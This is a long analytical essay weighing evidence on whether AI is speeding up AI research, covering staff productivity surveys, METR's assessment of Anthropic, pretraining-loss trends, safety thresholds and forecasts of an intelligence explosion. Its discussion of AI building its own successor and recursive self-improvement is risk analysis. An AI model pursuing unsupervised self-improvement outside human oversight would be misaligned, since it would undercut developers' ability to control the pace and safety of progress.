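The difference arises because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week analyzing experiments. With AI, the same analysis takes her 20 hours, and she spends the other 20 building dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. All of this would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say that she works three times as fast, although she is only twice as fast at her old tasks. If the dashboards are worth as much to her team as ten hours of her old analysis, the value of her week's work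 has risen by 25 percent.

Anthropic worded its question to exclude such extra projects. METR suspects that respondents included them anyway, by estimating how long the tasks they now do with AI would have taken by hand.

METR's survey has its own weaknesses. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Two of the questions about value should have produced matching answers but did not. METR also examined the seven people who answered tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. It was confident from their published work that two had exaggerated, and it had doubts about two more. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value.

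METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew how badly developers in METR's 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed. METR leans toward thinking this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but admits the employees may have overcorrected.

Records of actual work are also inconclusive. METR (2026) analyzed the sessions of seven of its technical staff with Claude Code in January and estimated that the agent saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they used it for. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people choose tasks that suit the agent, and some of those tasks were worth doing only because the agent made them quick. Randomized trials could test the estimate, but METR has found it hard to recruit developers who will work without AI.

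On this evidence, the fourfold figure is probably too high as a measure of value. A figure near 2 is a better guess for technical workers in general, though Anthropic's researchers may well gain more, since they had a stronger model and know how to use it. Participants in METR's survey estimated their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027, so they also believe it is rising.

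Estimates also differ on how much a given gain in labor speeds up progress. Anthropic has estimated that AI would need to make its staff roughly 40 times as productive, about ten times the current gain, to double the overall pace through this channel. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this estimate very unlikely and guesses that a fivefold acceleration of labor would be enough.

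The gap matters even at today's level. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of labor productivity, as in many economic models, Anthropic's estimate implies that a true fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by about 30 percent (4^0.19 ≈ 1.3), while Redwood's implies about 80 percent (4^0.43 ≈ 1.8). A twofold gain would speed it up by about 14 or 35 percent. Both estimates are guesses about how much experiments and compute limit research, and there is little public data on this, but in all four cases the pace of progress less than doubles.

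### A survey used as reassurance

Anthropic has also used staff surveys to argue that AI was not yet doing too much of its research. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research, based partly on a survey of employees who used the model. The survey that Anthropic published with Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 participants.

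METR reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse, and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters in a survey that small. METR's more basic criticism was that the report focused on full automation and did not consider that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

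METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. METR recommends that later surveys ask about value instead of speed, and give managers or people who study productivity priority over individual employees.

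### What the companies stand to gain

AI companies have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the coding agents that they say are transforming their own work, so the figures they publish also help advertise those products. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, published its June account while preparing to sell shares to the public. Appearing close to automating research may also help a company attract investors and staff.

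The same documents also contain warnings that would be unusual in a sales pitch. Anthropic's June article supported building the means for a verified slowdown across the industry. OpenAI released its September data over a holiday weekend. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules. These warnings may be sincere, but they are more persuasive if progress looks fast, so the companies still have an incentive to overstate it.

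Companies also have reasons to understate how much of their research AI does. They want to keep successful methods from their rivals, and evidence of rapid acceleration can alarm the public, invite regulation and trigger a company's own safety commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although Anthropic had not said so.

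Even the outside experts are not fully independent of the AI companies. Pachocki co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, as did Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also co-wrote the June article that the paper cites. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

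METR also depends on the companies for permission to publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more internal data than any outsider had described before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

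## Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI is making AI research much faster, models should be improving faster than they used to. Several measures suggest that they are. But the measures give different dates for the change, and some of the speedup came too early for AI assistance to explain.

### The length of tasks

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR rates each task in a test set by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR originally estimated that this length doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on a later update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four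 months, or eightfold growth a year.

The time horizon measured for any single model is much less certain than the trend. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that the test set had few very long tasks, that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person, and that the best models were already close to the top of what the tests could measure. In January she had predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low.

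In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

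An error in the horizons affects the doubling time if it grows with the length of the task, but not if it multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, who finish sooner than a typical programmer would, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are and progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

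*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), another update, added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on judgment than on coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so its continuation is not a further speed-up.

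### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning in post-training and models used more inference compute on each answer. One of the four metrics Epoch AI examined, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on.

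AI assistance can't have caused much of the 2024 acceleration, because coding agents were still poor. METR's trial in early 2025 found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. So a new training method, developed mostly by people, can roughly double the pace of progress without any feedback loop.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that later methods mostly make use of it. He published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of the training data.

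Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted OpenAI's models by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. They left out an unreleased model. The break came in February 2026. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year before it, and fell by about 0.156 a year after it:

0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 7.1

At these rates, the loss fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the three years before. That is surprising because, with unchanged methods, each further cut in loss takes a larger increase in compute, so the curve should flatten if compute grows steadily.

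But the factor of seven is fragile. It is based on 13 models, and METR's estimates range from four to ten depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier slope was also unusually flat. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the loss had fallen twice as fast before 2026, the same progress in 2026 would have given a ratio of about 3.5.

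OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the graph understates the earlier progress and exaggerates the later acceleration.

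gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that does not involve AI assistance. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could also apply computing power that it had been unable to use well before. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation. I agree that it fits the timing well, but it doesn't rule out that AI helped with the repairs.

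Measures of overall capability show no matching break in early 2026. The table gives the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models on the company's code and their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on data Anthropic published in December.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
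|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss hardly changed, because most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

On December 5, METR researchers suggested a reason for the mismatch. Models differ in how well they use a long output, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even if the loss stays the same. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from this skill before 2026 and more from better base models afterwards, its models' scores could have climbed steadily while their loss stalled and then dropped. Techkoll notes that METR presents this only as a possible explanation.

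A comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download, supports the idea that loss fails to capture a lot of AI progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast ECI scores rise among reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. These scores rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent).

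Anthropic's loss figures show a smaller change in pace than OpenAI's. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2 had reached 0.237 by November, which is about the same pace. An unreleased November model reached 0.225, which would double the pace, but measuring from one model's release to a date before another's release makes progress look faster than it was. The two companies used different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable.

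OpenAI's record is good evidence that its pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI progress as a whole sped up by roughly a factor of seven.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic used much better data. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. They also examined figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount and AI use, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

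METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the AECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to do the analysis, and other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

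When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. With that share, if progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80 percent from the public version.

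Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers for this to be true. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. Suppose methods supplied 60 percent of it before. To double the total with no change in the growth of compute, they would have to advance about 2.7 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.
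2. Better methods take both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute does not grow faster, labor has to rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. This takes the estimate to about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain from using the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. But self-reports have been badly wrong before, and the assumption that labor and compute matter equally is a guess. Under the two assumptions from Anthropic and Redwood Research described earlier, a true twelvefold gain would make progress 1.6 or 2.9 times as fast. A doubling of the pace is therefore believable if the staff are roughly right, but their agreement with Cotra's figure doesn't show that they are.

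Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could say when a finding depended on it. The redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, but not its conclusion that it had seen none that would clearly prevent further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the AECI. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

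### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic has its own definition of dramatic acceleration in its policy on which safeguards its models need. As Cotra describes it, the definition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It also requires AI to be a plausible cause, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

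In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version, which was less definite. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

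METR's criticism seems fair. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, so readers of the public report would have thought the threshold was further away than it was.

In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Either basis is enough under the policy. But a company can expect a doubling before one has happened, so the statement is weaker evidence about the present than it sounds.

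### Other explanations for the speed-up

The measures changed pace at different times:

| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace relative to old |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, best score from any developer | April 2024 | 1.9× |
| METR time horizons | During 2024 | 1.4–2× |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9× |
| Pretraining loss, OpenAI's models | February 2026 | 4–10× |

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues from these dates that large-scale training for reasoning may have sped up progress at OpenAI first and at Anthropic later. The 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, which adopted the method first. Anthropic's trend showed no break then, but it showed a similar one in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two.

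This is a serious alternative, and METR's view that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025 partly supports it. From now on, a new training method should produce a steeper straight line, while growing help from AI should keep bending the line upward. The latest scores slightly favor the second explanation. Anthropic's internal models went from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, or about 32 to 62 points a year depending on the exact dates, compared with about 29 in METR's trend. But this compares very few models, and they may differ in size.

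More training compute is a less likely explanation, since METR saw the figures and ruled out a faster increase in compute as the cause. Hiring is harder to dismiss. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one of them as the biggest factor. However, Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so extra staff explain a faster pace only if their number or quality began to grow faster. Another researcher favored a factor unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

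Part of the acceleration could also come from the choice of models. Released models alone can be fitted with a single jump at Mythos Preview, which belongs to a larger family than the Opus models, and the same slope before and after. METR rejects this reading. dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep also fits the data well, and suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently.

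Totals can also mislead when companies grow at different rates. Todd showed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Throughout that period, OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total accelerated because Anthropic made up a growing share of it. An industry-wide capability trend can likewise steepen when a faster-improving company takes the lead, even if no company has sped up.

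I think Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has likely sped up by a factor of 1.5 to 2. It is plausible that AI caused most of this speedup, but the public evidence for that is much weaker.

### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's loss figures in reply to OpenAI's. He wrote that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on AI development, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

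More importantly for an intelligence explosion, he also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer. 机器之心 reports that outsiders have generally overestimated these figures, and that Kaplan thinks improved algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. He even thinks a company might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any training run.

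This would change several inputs to the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which each ECI point has to add about 15 percent to research effort for acceleration to sustain itself. The first is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose models improve each year as much as a twelvefold increase in compute would allow. Outsiders who believe that training compute grew fourfold would attribute a threefold gain to algorithms, but if compute only doubled, the algorithmic gain was sixfold. With research effort growing threefold, the returns to research would rise from 1 to about 1.6, and the required gain per point would fall from 15 percent to about 9 percent, almost exactly what Cunningham and colleagues estimated the gain to be.

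But Kaplan's statement does not by itself show that efficiency rose faster. If outsiders overestimated the compute of every Claude model by the same factor, correcting the error would not change the estimated yearly growth in compute. A limit of 10^26 also does not show how quickly training runs grew below it.

The second input is the conversion between efficiency and capability. Cunningham and colleagues equate each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency with 6.5 ECI points. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would equal a thirtyfold efficiency gain, even though the base model hardly changed. A single conversion rate probably can't describe both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

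Smaller training runs would also weaken the argument by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic gains depend on ever larger scale. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies still need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

### Ramez Naam's objection

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that charts of benchmark progress greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI completes. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizon inferred from benchmarks was 33 times the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure from Google's.

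Other evidence supports the same conclusion. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Real projects have requirements that these tests don't cover.

This kind of gap does not show that progress is slow. If AI's time horizon were always 33 times shorter on real tasks than on benchmark tasks, both horizons would double equally often. The real-task horizon would lag by about five doublings, which is less than two years at four months per doubling.

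Naam's better point is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If this continued, it would be strong evidence against a broad acceleration, but four months is a short time, and the mix of tasks can change. Researchers who trust their agents more tend to give them harder and vaguer work, which holds down the success rate even as the agents improve.

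Those who think progress has sped up also reply that public data leave out the strongest systems. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the acceleration is visible only if one includes companies' internal models. This is a reply to the claim that the trend has not changed, but not to Naam's claim about usefulness, because the internal models' scores also come from benchmarks.

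### Mathematical proofs and paid work

Some commentators have called the mathematical results of autumn 2026 the start of the singularity. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the help of AI, followed in November. In early December, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem and an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

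These results show that AI can do original work at the highest level in at least one field. They are much weaker evidence of a feedback loop, because none of them is a method for training better models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a similar burst of discoveries in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, which implies that it had not yet happened.

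A sudden run of proofs also doesn't require a sudden gain in ability. If a high jumper improves by one centimeter a year, and ten famous bars are all set between 2.00 and 2.02 meters, she will clear none of them for years and then all of them within three. Famous open problems may be similarly close together in difficulty, since each has withstood roughly the same effort from the best human mathematicians.

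Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof. A computer can score some AI research too, for example by calculating pretraining loss. But checking a proof usually takes little time or computing power, while checking whether a training method works at full scale can take months and thousands of chips. The proofs are therefore some evidence that AI will find good ideas for training, but they don't show that companies can test those ideas any faster.

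The Remote Labor Index is a better test of whether progress extends beyond such fields. It gives AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. The next-best models in its table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21 percent.

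That is a very large gain in about a year on work that a computer cannot simply mark right or wrong, so it is evidence against the view that AI is improving only at mathematics and code. But freelance projects come with a client's brief and a defined product, unlike the choice of a research direction. In Epoch AI's test on its own work, Fable 5.2 did not meet the standard for an employee on any task.

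The index also can't show whether progress has accelerated, because it has no results from before October 2025. Percentages of this kind tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly near the top, even when the underlying ability improves at a constant rate.

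## What researchers and forecasters expect

Measurements of AI progress stop at the present, so any claim about the next few years depends partly on judgment. A well-informed person's judgment is evidence, but it is stronger evidence if similar predictions have been accurate.

### The record so far

In 1965, I. J. Good thought that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong. By 2000, computers could beat the best humans at chess, but no machine came close to surpassing people at every intellectual activity.

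Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In 2023, when that deadline passed, the best AI models were still well below human experts at most work. Vinge could still have been right about the means if the chips of 2023 were powerful enough and only the software was missing, but nobody can check this. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) recalls in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Vinge expected superhuman intelligence itself to arrive between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended. In late 2026 AI can prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, yet it fails at some routine office work, so Vinge's prediction may turn out to be right or a little early.

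Recent forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, at least on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the error is less dramatic than it sounds. But the institute had found the same tendency on three earlier benchmarks.

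We can't infer much about an intelligence explosion from either record. Good and Vinge are only two people, and a forecaster who underestimates test scores may still overestimate what those scores lead to.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, and four others had done so before. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

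Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which models become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, and finally carry out whole projects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

The interviewees agreed much less about an explosion, and 16 of the interviews include doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. Epoch AI's test a year later supports those two, since the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

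The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Everyone at a leading company took the subject seriously and said they discussed it regularly at work. One PhD student said that raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Several things could explain this split. Company researchers have watched models overcome one supposed limit after another, and they see new models first. Academic culture rewards criticism, and the field has a long history of broken promises. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to leave a university for an AI company, so company opinion partly reflects who chose to work there. The interviews can't show how much each reason matters.

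The sample is a bigger problem. Field and colleagues deliberately searched for people who had worked on the subject, and only 25 of the 182 they invited took part. Those 25 were probably more interested in it than the rest. So "20 of 25" doesn't mean that 80 percent of AI researchers share the view, and Field and colleagues don't claim it does.

The definitions also made agreement easier. The interviewers described automated AI research as the work of systems "able to meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which is close to the weak claim that AI helps to build AI. The counts are also approximate. According to the summary, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research models for companies or governments, but in the detailed results only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this. One researcher developed the categories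 alone, and Claude sorted some of the answers.

The participants also named events that would change their minds. A nonprofit researcher suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. A year later, Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. If that were accurate, AI would already have reached the milestone, but staff have overestimated such gains before.

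### The odds of a threefold acceleration

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent.

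The question measured progress by effective compute, which accounts for both the size of training runs and the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold. Forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

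That is a demanding standard. Suppose effective compute grew twelvefold a year in those six years. The total growth was then

12⁶ ≈ 3 million

To match it in two years, effective compute would have to grow 12³, or about 1,700-fold, a year.

METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' rose only from 20 to 20.5 percent. This suggests that the two groups disagreed partly about how soon AI could do such work. Both groups thought success on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would be weak evidence, because many already expected it by 2027.

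The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. For every extreme event in the survey, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when they assumed that AI progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold. Superforecasters doubted that faster AI progress would overcome physical obstacles so quickly.

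With only 18 participants, one or two different people could have changed these medians noticeably. METR itself calls the results only suggestive.

The events of 2026 are relevant to the forecast but do not settle it. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, with an upper range of about threefold. But the estimate covers only one company's progress on well-specified tasks, and the comparison is with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, not from 2018 to 2024. Progress in the best models across all developers had already sped up in 2024, so the increase over the older baseline could be larger. However, the two speed-ups should not be multiplied, because Anthropic's own trend showed no break in 2024.

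The last two-year period that ends before 2029 begins on January 1, 2027. If progress starts that period at twice the old pace and speeds up steadily, it must reach four times the old pace by the end of 2028 to average three times. This is possible if AI keeps adding to the acceleration, and 8 percent now looks too low. If the recent speed-up was a single jump, progress will still fall short of the threshold.

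The Forecasting Research Institute designed its late-2025 survey partly to study whether AI could speed up its own development. But the published highlights cover benchmarks, hiring, company valuations and data centers, and give no probability of such an acceleration. Individuals and small groups have made more specific forecasts since then.

### Jack Clark's 60 percent

In the May 4 issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026) gave a "likely chance (60%+)" that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028, meaning an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end of the essay, he restated this as about a 60 percent chance of a frontier model that can train its successor by itself. He gave 30 percent for the end of 2027.

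These two numbers imply that if 2027 ends without such a system, the chance of one in 2028 is 30 ÷ 70, or about 43 percent.

Clark based his forecast mainly on public evidence, much of it from benchmarks. In September 2024 the best AI system could reproduce the results of about 21 percent of the research papers in the hardest part of one test, and by December 2025 the figure was over 95 percent. On a test of speeding up a small training program, Claude models improved from a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025 to a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

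Clark argues that AI may not need brilliant ideas to automate its own development because most progress is routine engineering, as Anthropic also argued a month later. He still thinks some creativity is necessary, so he gives 2027 a lower probability. He says that if the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a basic deficiency in current methods. That commitment is useful, although a miss would not by itself prove his 60 percent forecast wrong.

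Clark's forecast about automation could come true without an intelligence explosion. An AI could train its successor unaided, but take as long as people do now and produce only a modest improvement. By Clark's own account, AI without new insights would improve itself more slowly than AI with them.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a detailed story of how AI might develop. In it, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027.

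The date in the title *AI 2027* is earlier than even the lead author's median forecast, though readers often take it as the team's prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. The most likely year can come before the median. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 25 percent chance, every other year less, and the years after 2027 a total of 65 percent, the median falls after 2027. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the article suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

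The amount of detail also makes the exact story unlikely. Lifland acknowledged this trade-off in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If a story contains ten independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 percent.

The authors have since revised their forecasts several times:

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
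|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Median three to five years later than in April |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors of the update |

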